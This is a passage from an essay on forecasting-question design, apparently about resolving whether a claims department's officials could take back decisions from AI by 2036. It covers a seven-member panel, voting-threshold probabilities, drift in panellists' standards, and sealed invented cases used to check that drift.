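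A panel of seven decides how the question resolves: two former officials who handled claims before AI did, two tribunal judges, an auditor, a software engineer and a representative of claimants. Because anyone named in 2027 might have died or retired by 2036, the resolution criteria name the organisations that will nominate the panellists, with a substitute for each organisation. No panellist may have worked for the department or its AI suppliers in the previous five years.

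As evidence, the panel sees the relevant laws and contracts, the number of trained officials, and the results of a test in which an outside auditor picks officials at random and has them decide 400 past claims unaided. The auditor runs the same test in 2027 to provide a baseline.

Members vote in secret, discuss the evidence, and vote in secret again. The question resolves Yes if at least five members vote Yes in the second round, and No otherwise. The platform publishes each member's reasons.

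The voting rule affects the forecasts. Suppose each member has an independent 80% chance of judging the evidence correctly:

| Votes needed for Yes | Chance of Yes if officials could take over | Chance of Yes if they couldn't |
|---|---|---|
| Four of seven | 97% | 3% |
| Five of seven | 85% | 0.5% |

Requiring five votes makes a mistaken Yes very unlikely, which is sensible if false reassurance would do more harm than a false alarm. But even forecasters who were certain that officials could take over should forecast only 85%. Mistakes would be more common than the table shows if the panel members all trusted the same misleading report.

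### Would the panel keep the same standards?

People's idea of what counts as reversible could change in nine years. By 2036, panellists may hardly remember an agency that worked without AI, and they may accept a retraining plan that a panel in 2027 would have considered unrealistic. They might also rely on AI to read the evidence, which would be a problem when they are judging whether officials could manage without it.

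A platform could test for this drift with invented cases. A panel in 2027 would judge them, and the platform would keep its verdicts sealed. The 2036 panel would judge the same cases without seeing those verdicts, then rank them together with the real department. The results might look like this, from the easiest case to reverse to the hardest:

| Invented case | 2027 panel | 2036 panel |
|---|---|---|
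| Officials still decide a third of claims unaided | Yes | Yes |
| Officials decide no claims, but enough of them do well in the test | Yes | Yes |
| Officials do well in the test, but the department must double their number in six months | No | Yes |
| Officials do badly in the test, but the department has a four-month retraining plan | No | Yes |
| Only the supplier can read the case files | No | No |

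Suppose the 2036 panel ranks the real department between the third and fourth cases and would itself vote Yes. The 2027 panel had already voted No on the third case, which is easier to reverse than the real department, so the answer by the 2027 standard is No.

The resolution criteria should specify in advance which standard applies. The 2027 standard is probably better, since the first forecasters had it in mind. The platform could then resolve the question by the department's place in the ranking and use the 2036 vote only as a sign of how far opinions had moved. This corrects for a panel that has become uniformly stricter or more lenient, but not for one that now ranks the cases in a different order, because no single cut-off would then reproduce the earlier verdicts.

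The earlier standard could also be out of date for good reasons. If agencies had learned to train new officials in a month, doubling their number in six months might be easy, and the 2027 panel would have been wrong to reject that case. The 2036 panel should therefore explain any verdict that differs from the 2027 panel's, so that readers can tell whether training has improved or the panel expects less of people.

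A survey such as the one in ZZ37 is open to the same drift, but it offers no earlier verdicts for comparison.

A platform could reduce the wait by convening a panel every three years instead of once. Forecasters would get their first score in 2030, and each panel could judge the previous panel's cases while some of the previous members were still available to explain them. This would be expensive, because every verdict needs seven informed people and a new test of officials. If a government already audited its AI systems, it could add the test to that audit, and the platform would pay only for the panel.
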